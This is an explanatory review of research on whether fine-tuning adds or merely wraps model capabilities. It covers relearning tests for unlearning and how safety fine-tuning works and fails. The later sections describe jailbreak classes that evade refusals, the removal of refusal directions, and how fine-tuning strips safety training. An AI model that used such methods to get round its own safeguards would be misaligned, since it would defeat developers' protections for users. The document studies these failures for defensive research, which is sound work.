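The old ability returned within 100 to 1,000 steps when *b* had been common in pre-training, but perfect accuracy took about 3,000 steps when *b* had been rare. The control needed about 4,500 steps and reached perfect accuracy only with the larger learning rate. The advantage over the control is therefore large when *b* had been common but modest when it had been rare, which is the case where the model had relied on the shortcut. Pruning gives more convincing evidence for that case.

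Because this fine-tuning was arguably not designed to remove anything, the team also trained models to answer incorrectly with the number of *b*s whenever asked to count *a*. Reverse fine-tuning restored the correct answer about as quickly as before.

They also built a small-scale version of a jailbreak. During pre-training, three symbols each served as an instruction to count, and two of them appeared only with *a*. The team then fine-tuned the model to count *b* using the third. When they used the third symbol to ask for *a*, the model failed. With either of the others, it counted *a* perfectly, provided *b* had been common enough in pre-training. Fine-tuning had changed the model's response to one way of asking but not to the others.

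### Stories without twists

The TinyStories experiments tested whether fine-tuning could remove a model's ability to write a plot twist. The simplest method was to fine-tune on a collection with all the twist stories removed. This barely worked, even judged by the model's output alone. At the larger learning rate, 44% of the stories it wrote when asked for a twist still had one. A stronger method also added the instruction "Twist" to stories without a twist, which taught the model to ignore the instruction and reduced the share to 12%.

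This is the same share as for the control, a model that had never seen a twist story in pre-training, so the comparison between the two is fair. The team trained both on twist stories. After 30 steps, 56% of the fine-tuned model's stories had a twist, compared with 31% of the control's. After 300 steps the figures were 69% and 44%, and after 3,000 they were 75% and 81%, with the control slightly ahead.

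These percentages are rough. Nearly all the percentages Jain and colleagues report are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each is probably based on about 16 stories, and the classifier used to detect twists was 92% accurate. The loss, which measures how well a model predicts the text of real twist stories, is more reliable. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached. Probes could still detect twists in these models' activations almost as well as before fine-tuning.

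### Three conclusions and their exceptions

Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and usually adds a wrapper on top of them, and that further training on a task that uses a wrapped capability quickly revives it. They warn that developers could accidentally remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for a seemingly unrelated task.

The warning extends beyond what the team tested. In reverse fine-tuning, they always trained the model on the ability it seemed to have lost, so they did not show that training on an unrelated task would have the same effect.

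In some cases, fine-tuning did damage a model's original capabilities. At the highest of four learning rates, it destroyed the counting program in a Tracr model, and reverse fine-tuning at a lower rate did not restore it. Another Tracr model found the fifth-largest letter in a string by first sorting the letters. Fine-tuning it at a much lower learning rate, 0.001, still damaged the sorting, and the model reached only 28.5% on its new task. At 0.0001, the sorting survived and the model reached 91.1%.

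Fine-tuning could also teach a model a new ability. The first row of the table shows a model that went from 27.1% to 99.8% at counting *b* when no shortcut was available. After a shorter pre-training, the starting point was only 5.2% and the result was the same. The model presumably reused some of its ability to count *a*, but it could not count *b* reliably before fine-tuning. One should therefore expect a wrapper when the steps are small and an existing ability nearly fits the new data. The study deliberately covers only fine-tuning at learning rates well below those of pre-training, which is common practice but not universal.

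### Larger models and the test for unlearning

Findings from models that count letters may not apply to models that converse. As some evidence that they do, Jain and colleagues point to contemporary work that reached similar conclusions in other settings, including *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, a study of how Llama-7B keeps track of objects in a text. But the choice of task may favour these conclusions. Wang, Hu and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, note that earlier studies, including the one on Llama-7B, used tasks at which the pre-trained model was already good. Their own study uses mathematical tasks on which fine-tuning brings large gains.

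The best evidence at larger scale comes from research on *unlearning*, the attempt to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Many unlearning methods are a form of fine-tuning, so if the wrapper account is right, they should mostly hide knowledge instead of deleting it. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) tested this by training unlearned models on ordinary web text. The models recovered their old performance, in most cases within 100 steps. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) restored most of the removed knowledge in a 7-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning it on a handful of unrelated examples. Łucki and colleagues also ran a separate pruning test, which they credit Jain's paper with inspiring. Both studies revived knowledge by training on other data, which the Cambridge experiments had not done.

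*Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) examined the internals of LLaMA and OLMo models and found that unlearning had changed how they retrieve knowledge. When the researchers restored the original activations, the answers largely returned. The unlearning also damaged unrelated abilities, so the change was less contained than a wrapper of 15 neurons.

One weakness of relearning as a test is that the extra training may teach the model the answers afresh, as Feng, Xu and colleagues, including Kirk, argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025). They took a model released before a set of questions about invented authors existed and trained it on some of the questions. Its accuracy also rose on the others, which were about different invented people. The model had no earlier knowledge of these people to revive, so the questions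 must have contained patterns that help with guessing.

Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test to avoid this. They retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first group. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy, which is hard to explain unless the knowledge was still in the weights.

Jain's CV states that reverse fine-tuning "has become the staple method for evaluating unlearning". This is fair for the general technique, which most researchers call relearning. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as frequently used. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers apply the term "unlearning" too loosely, recommends that every benchmark include recovery tests, with a model retrained without the data as the reference. Developers of unlearning methods also use relearning to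 test their own work. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), which proposes a way to make a model forget everything outside a chosen field, reports that 400 examples of general instruction data were enough to raise the success rate of attacks to about 40%.

The CV overstates Jain's role in originating the technique. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019) measured "re-learn time" in image classifiers four years before Jain's paper. It counted how many passes through the forgotten data a network needed to relearn it, compared this with a network that had never seen the data, and took fast relearning as a sign that the information was still in the weights. Later papers cite Jain's, but not always for this technique. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) lists it among several works showing that changes made after pre-training are often easy to undo. Jain and colleagues contributed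 by using the test alongside pruning and probing, in models where they knew what there was to recover.

### Can longer training add abilities?

Since 2024, the debate over whether later training adds capabilities has shifted to reinforcement learning. In this method, a model produces answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward, such as correct solutions to mathematical problems. Researchers often measure the result by *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the original model can solve a problem in one of 64 attempts, and training makes it succeed on the first attempt, then training has arguably made an existing ability more reliable.

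*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concluded that models trained with the methods of the time stayed within the limits of the models they started from. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found a similar pattern on 29 school-level mathematics problems that a small model solved only after training. The untrained model solved 23.5% of them on a single random attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. But when the researchers trained for another 2,000 steps after learning seemed to have stopped, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they regard as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

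Some of what reinforcement learning does looks much like a wrapper. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that starting a Qwen3 model's answer with a cue such as "Alright" recovers much of the benefit of RL without any training.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), however, reports a strong counterexample to the view that reinforcement learning only makes occasional successes more frequent. It used a family of puzzles on which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did not fully solve a single test case in 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning in several stages, the model solved all of them. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, suggests that both sides may be right about different tasks, because training sharpens what a model can already do but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its competence.

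The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. Pass@k measures only finished answers, whereas Jain and colleagues' definition also counts results that a model computes internally but never outputs. A model that fails a puzzle 128 times may still carry out most of the necessary steps in its layers. Probing the Qwen3 model before its training would help show whether reinforcement learning taught the model those steps or only how to connect them.

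## How safety fine-tuning works and fails, in small models and in Llama

If fine-tuning mostly adds a wrapper to abilities that a model keeps, safety fine-tuning should leave harmful abilities in place and change only when the model uses them. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (NeurIPS 2024), Jain, Lubana, Kemal Oksuz, Tom Joy, Philip Torr, Amartya Sanyal and Dokania look for that change in the weights and use it to explain why jailbreaks succeed. Most of their experiments again use a small transformer and an artificial language.

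### Safe and unsafe requests in an artificial language

Whether a request is harmful often depends on the combination of the task and its subject. Designing a bicycle is fine, and so is recounting the history of bombs, but designing a bomb is not. The team therefore split each request into *operators* (the tasks) and *operands* (the material they act on). An operator is a symbol for a fixed substitution that replaces each letter with a particular counterpart. An operand is a string of 15 to 25 letters generated by a grammar. Every input has two operators, and the correct output is the string after both substitutions.

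The grammar builds each string through several levels of intermediate symbols, and the team divided the symbols at the third level into two groups. Eight of the ten operators count as safe for strings that come from the first group, but only two do for strings from the second. Two operators are safe for both groups, two are unsafe for both, and the safety of the other six depends on the string. An input is unsafe if both its operators are unsafe for its string, and the model should respond to it by repeating a single symbol that stands for a refusal. The inputs are harmless, but the model has to learn a rule much like the one in real safety training, because the safety of most operators depends on the string.

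Two more operators appear in pre-training but not in safety training. Each performs the same substitution as one of the other ten. They represent a language that a chatbot has learned but that its safety data does not cover.

### Three training methods

After 100,000 steps of pre-training and instruction training, the team trained the model for another 10,000 steps with one of three safety methods. Below, y⁺ is the response the developer wants and y⁻ is the one to avoid. For an unsafe input, y⁺ is the refusal and y⁻ is the correct substitution, and for a safe input they swap. ℓ(y) is the model's loss on a response y.

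- *Supervised safety fine-tuning* minimizes ℓ(y⁺), so the model learns only from good responses.
- *Unlearning* minimizes ℓ(y⁺) − γℓ(y⁻), which also makes the bad response less likely. The team kept the weight γ small, at 0.1 or 0.01.
- *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) compares the model with a copy from before safety training, whose loss is ℓ₀. It maximizes log σ(β[ℓ₀(y⁺) − ℓ(y⁺)] − γ[ℓ₀(y⁻) − ℓ(y⁻)]), where β and γ are weights and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The score rises as the good response becomes more likely than it was and the bad one less likely, but once the gap is wide, widening it further gains little.

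The jailbreaks in the table belong to two broad classes. In *competing objectives* jailbreaks, the input combines something safe with something unsafe, either in its operators or in its string. In *mismatched generalization* jailbreaks, the input uses an operator that safety training left out. "Complies" means that the model performs the substitutions.

| Method | Learning rate | Safe: complies | Unsafe: refuses | Unsafe: complies | Mixed operators: complies | Mixed string: complies | Left-out operator: complies |
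|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervised | 10⁻⁵ | 99.7% | 100% | 72.8% | 92.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Supervised | 10⁻⁴ | 99.9% | 99.8% | 51.6% | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 10⁻⁵ | 98.7% | 100% | 40.7% | 56.1% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| DPO | 10⁻⁴ | 98.6% | 99.6% | 11.8% | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Unlearning | 10⁻⁵ | 99.7% | 99.9% | 31.2% | 51.2% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Unlearning | 10⁻⁴ | 99.8% | 99.9% | 5.0% | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |

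All six models look almost perfect if judged only by their refusals. DPO and unlearning resist mixed operators much better than supervised training does, but no method does much against the other two attacks. Larger training steps made those two attacks slightly more successful against DPO and unlearning. The result for left-out operators is partly due to the experiment's design, because nothing in the safety data marked them as unsafe. The only clue was that they had the same effect as operators the model had been trained to refuse.

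The two columns for unsafe inputs seem to contradict each other, because a model cannot refuse 99.8% of the time and also comply 51.6% of the time. Jain and colleagues do not address this. They score each output letter separately, and they probably gave the model the correct earlier letters when they scored compliance. If so, the compliance column measures whether the model continues a forbidden answer that has already begun, which the supervised model often does. The jailbreak columns may then overstate what an attacker could get from a model that has to start the answer itself.

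### What changes in the weights

Each block of a transformer contains a small two-layer network, called an MLP. Let W be the weights of its first layer before safety training and W + ΔW the weights afterwards. Given an incoming activation a, the layer produces Wa before safety training and Wa + ΔWa afterwards.

The paper's abstract describes unsafe inputs as moving into the null space of the weights. Jain and colleagues mean the null space of the transpose, Wᵀ, also called the left null space of W, rather than the null space of W itself, which contains the inputs that W maps to zero. The left null space contains every output vector y for which Wᵀy = 0, so y is at right angles to everything W can produce. Safety training therefore adds a component to the activations that the original layer could not have produced.

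One can write the addition as a sum:

ΔWa = Σ σᵢ (vᵢ · a) uᵢ

Each vᵢ is an input direction, each uᵢ is an output direction, and σᵢ is a strength. The product vᵢ · a determines how strongly the input triggers the change, and uᵢ determines where the change moves the output. For the paper's account to hold, the vᵢ must pick out unsafe inputs and the uᵢ must lie mostly in the null space of Wᵀ.

As a small example (not from the paper), let W have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and let ΔW have the rows (0, 0) and (0, 2). Every output of W lies along the first axis, so the null space of Wᵀ is the second axis. Every output of ΔW lies along this second axis.

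| Input a | Wa | ΔWa | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe: (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Unsafe: (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Jailbreak: (0.9, 0.1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0.2) | (1, 0.2) |

Before training, the layer gave all three inputs the same output. After training, the output for the unsafe input differs clearly from the other two, and later layers can learn to turn that difference into a refusal. ΔW barely changes the output for the jailbreak, which stays close to the output for the safe input. The unsafe input's new output, (1, 2), still contains the original output, (1, 0), as one would expect of a wrapper. The null space of W itself is a different line, through (1, −1), and contains none of these inputs.

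In the last two of the model's six blocks, the team measured how much of each uᵢ lay in the null space of Wᵀ. The share was very large, and clearly larger than in a baseline model that the team had fine-tuned only to follow instructions. The comparison is needed because the layer turns 192 numbers into 768, so its outputs can fill at most 192 of the 768 dimensions, and even a random direction would typically have about √(576/768), or 87%, of its length in the null space. The team also reports the pattern for the MLP's second layer, which turns 768 numbers back into 192, so its dimensions alone would not produce a large share. The null space there is approximate and consists of directions that W uses very little.

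On the input side, ΔW had a much larger effect on unsafe inputs than on safe ones, where its effect was close to zero. Both patterns developed gradually during safety training.

The best evidence that ΔW causes the refusals comes from scaling it. The team replaced the weights with W + αΔW and varied α from 0 to 1.5. As α rose, safe and unsafe activations moved further apart. Values above 1, which extend the change past where training stopped, made the supervised model more resistant to jailbreaks with little loss on safe inputs. Raising α above 1 did not work for DPO or unlearning, but adding the ΔW from a stronger method to the supervised model did help.

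### Clusters of activations, and inputs that land in the wrong one

To measure the separation, Jain and colleagues computed the average activation for safe inputs, μ_S, and for unsafe ones, μ_U. For an input x with activation a(x), they then calculated

τ(x) = ‖a(x) − μ_U‖ − ‖a(x) − μ_S‖

τ is positive when x is closer to the safe average and negative when it is closer to the unsafe one. In the example above, τ is 2 for the safe input, −2 for the unsafe one and 1.6 for the jailbreak. In the trained models, safe and unsafe inputs formed clear clusters, mainly in the later layers, and the gap was wider for DPO and unlearning than for supervised training. K-means clustering, which uses no labels, could also separate the two groups in the later layers.

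The unsafe cluster also changed shape. In the last block of the DPO model, a single direction came to account for nearly 62% of the cluster's spread by the team's measure, compared with 12% for the safe cluster. This makes sense if the model is learning to give all unsafe inputs the same answer.

For the jailbreaks, the team analysed only successful attacks. The activations for these were closer to the safe cluster, and more so for the stronger attacks. When attacks added optimized vectors to the input, the activations moved closer to the safe cluster as the number of vectors allowed increased. This is not very surprising, because a model computes its output from its activations, so by the last layers an input that it answers could hardly have the same activations as one that it refuses. It is more informative that successful jailbreaks barely triggered ΔW, which suggests that the model fails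 to recognize the input as unsafe, rather than recognizing it and then failing to refuse.

Safety training also made the model less sensitive to tiny changes in unsafe inputs and more sensitive to tiny changes in safe ones, as measured by the size of the gradient. Jain and colleagues expect the lower sensitivity to unsafe inputs to make attacks harder to construct. But small gradients can also be a sign of gradient masking, as in the vision transformers that Jain studied. The table gives some reason for caution, because attacks with mixed strings and left-out operators need no gradients and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

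### Which results carry over to Llama

The team compared Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their chat versions, using 500 safe and 500 unsafe instructions, each pairing a task with an object. They wrote about 50 of each kind by hand, expanded the sets with GPT-4 and kept 100 for evaluation.

| Finding in the small models | Check on Llama |
|---|---|
| Safe and unsafe activations form clusters | Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B |
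| ΔW lies mostly in the null space of Wᵀ | Llama-2 7B |
| Training shifts unsafe activations more than safe ones | Llama-2 7B |
| A larger α widens the gap between clusters | Llama-2 7B |
| ΔW is triggered mainly by unsafe inputs | None reported |
| Sensitivity falls for unsafe inputs | None reported |
| DPO and unlearning separate the clusters more than supervised training | None reported |
| Jailbreaks barely trigger ΔW and land near the safe cluster | None reported |

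The evidence for clusters is good, because Llama-2 7B did not have them before its chat training. The null-space result is weaker. Meta never released a version of Llama-2 with instruction training but no safety training, so ΔW here is the whole difference between the base and chat models. In the small models, the comparison with instruction training linked the null space to safety, and that comparison is missing for Llama. Llama's MLPs also expand their input in the first layer, so a large share in the null space is partly expected by chance.

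The paper bases its explanation of jailbreaks only on the small models. Its appendix includes examples of jailbreaks that worked on Llama-2 70B chat, but no measurements of that model's activations.

### One refusal direction or many?

Other researchers were studying refusal in full-sized models at the same time. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that removing a single direction from a model's activations suppresses its refusals, while adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. Jain and colleagues describe their own intervention as similar in spirit, and both results indicate that much of a model's safety behavior depends on a simple change that can be removed.

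Later work suggests that refusal is more complex than this. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions, in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found that their directions typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6 (identical directions would score 1, perpendicular ones 0). Yet steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of refusal features shared by all the categories, with other features shaping the style of refusal in each. Jain's small models had only one kind of harm and one refusal symbol, so they could hardly have shown this variety. That design may partly explain why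 their unsafe cluster had a single dominant direction.

A more serious conflict is over whether a jailbroken model processes a harmful request as safe. *Minionese* also describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal at the tokens that follow it. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Jain and colleagues measured from the last letter of the input onwards, where the model is about to respond, so they may have captured something closer to Zhao's refusal signal and missed a harmfulness signal elsewhere. This matters in practice because monitoring the harmfulness signal could catch a jailbreak that the model answers.

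### Why safety training is fragile

If safety depends on a small, identifiable change in the weights, developers might protect it by preventing later training from altering that change. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They extracted the main directions of the difference in weights between each base model and its aligned version. They did the same for versions they had trained on safety data alone, which avoids the problem with Jain's Llama comparison. Then they fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each new update that lay in those directions.

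That part had more effect than an equally large part in random directions, but it increased both mathematical performance and harmfulness. In another test, the training data was 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. Removing the supposed safety directions from the resulting update hurt mathematical performance more than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness no further. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is entangled with general learning. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026), in its review of the field, also describes safety as spread across many directions.

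This counts against using Jain's mechanism as a simple defence, but not necessarily against the mechanism itself. Jain and colleagues asked which inputs trigger ΔW, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues asked what later training can achieve in the same directions. A direction could carry a refusal signal and still be useful for learning mathematics. The two papers' findings on activations seem to conflict more directly, since Ponkshe and colleagues find that harmful and helpful prompts occupy overlapping regions. But their measure of overlap compares the main directions in which two sets of vectors extend, which can be the same even when the sets sit apart, whereas τ compares distances from two averages.

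*LoX* (2025) applies extrapolation to larger models to help their safety survive later fine-tuning. It starts from an aligned model and adds an extra multiple of the alignment update, much as Jain and colleagues did with α above 1. It amplifies only the update's strongest directions, using the smallest number that recovers nearly all of the aligned model's safety. These directions may be enough to produce safe behaviour even if they also affect other behaviour, so the method is compatible with the findings of Ponkshe and colleagues.

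*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found that fine-tuning can weaken safety even when the data contains nothing harmful, which supports the Cambridge study's warning about unrelated tasks. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* reports that better choices of learning rate, batch size and number of steps cut unsafe responses in Llama models from 16% to about 5%, with no special safety method. This fits the earlier finding that smaller steps do less damage to existing abilities. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the researchers detected unsafe responses by matching keywords, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety* found that trivial changes in procedure can change safety scores surprisingly.

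### The connection with Gemma Scope

According to Jain's CV, insights from this paper led *Gemma Scope* to stress how useful sparse autoencoders could be for safety. These networks break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that people can interpret them. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues released more than 400 of these autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope* (2024).

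The CV's claim is stronger than the source supports. Lieberum and colleagues cite Jain's paper once, in a list of open problems, next to the question of what fine-tuning does to a model's internals. They describe the citations in that list as possible starting points that may not address exactly the same question. The list also includes detecting and fixing jailbreaks, but they don't cite Jain there.

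Lieberum and colleagues report a result that is closer to Jain's work than the citation is. Autoencoders they trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B worked almost as well on the chat version. They speculate that fine-tuning mostly reweights features the base model already has and adds a few specific to chat.
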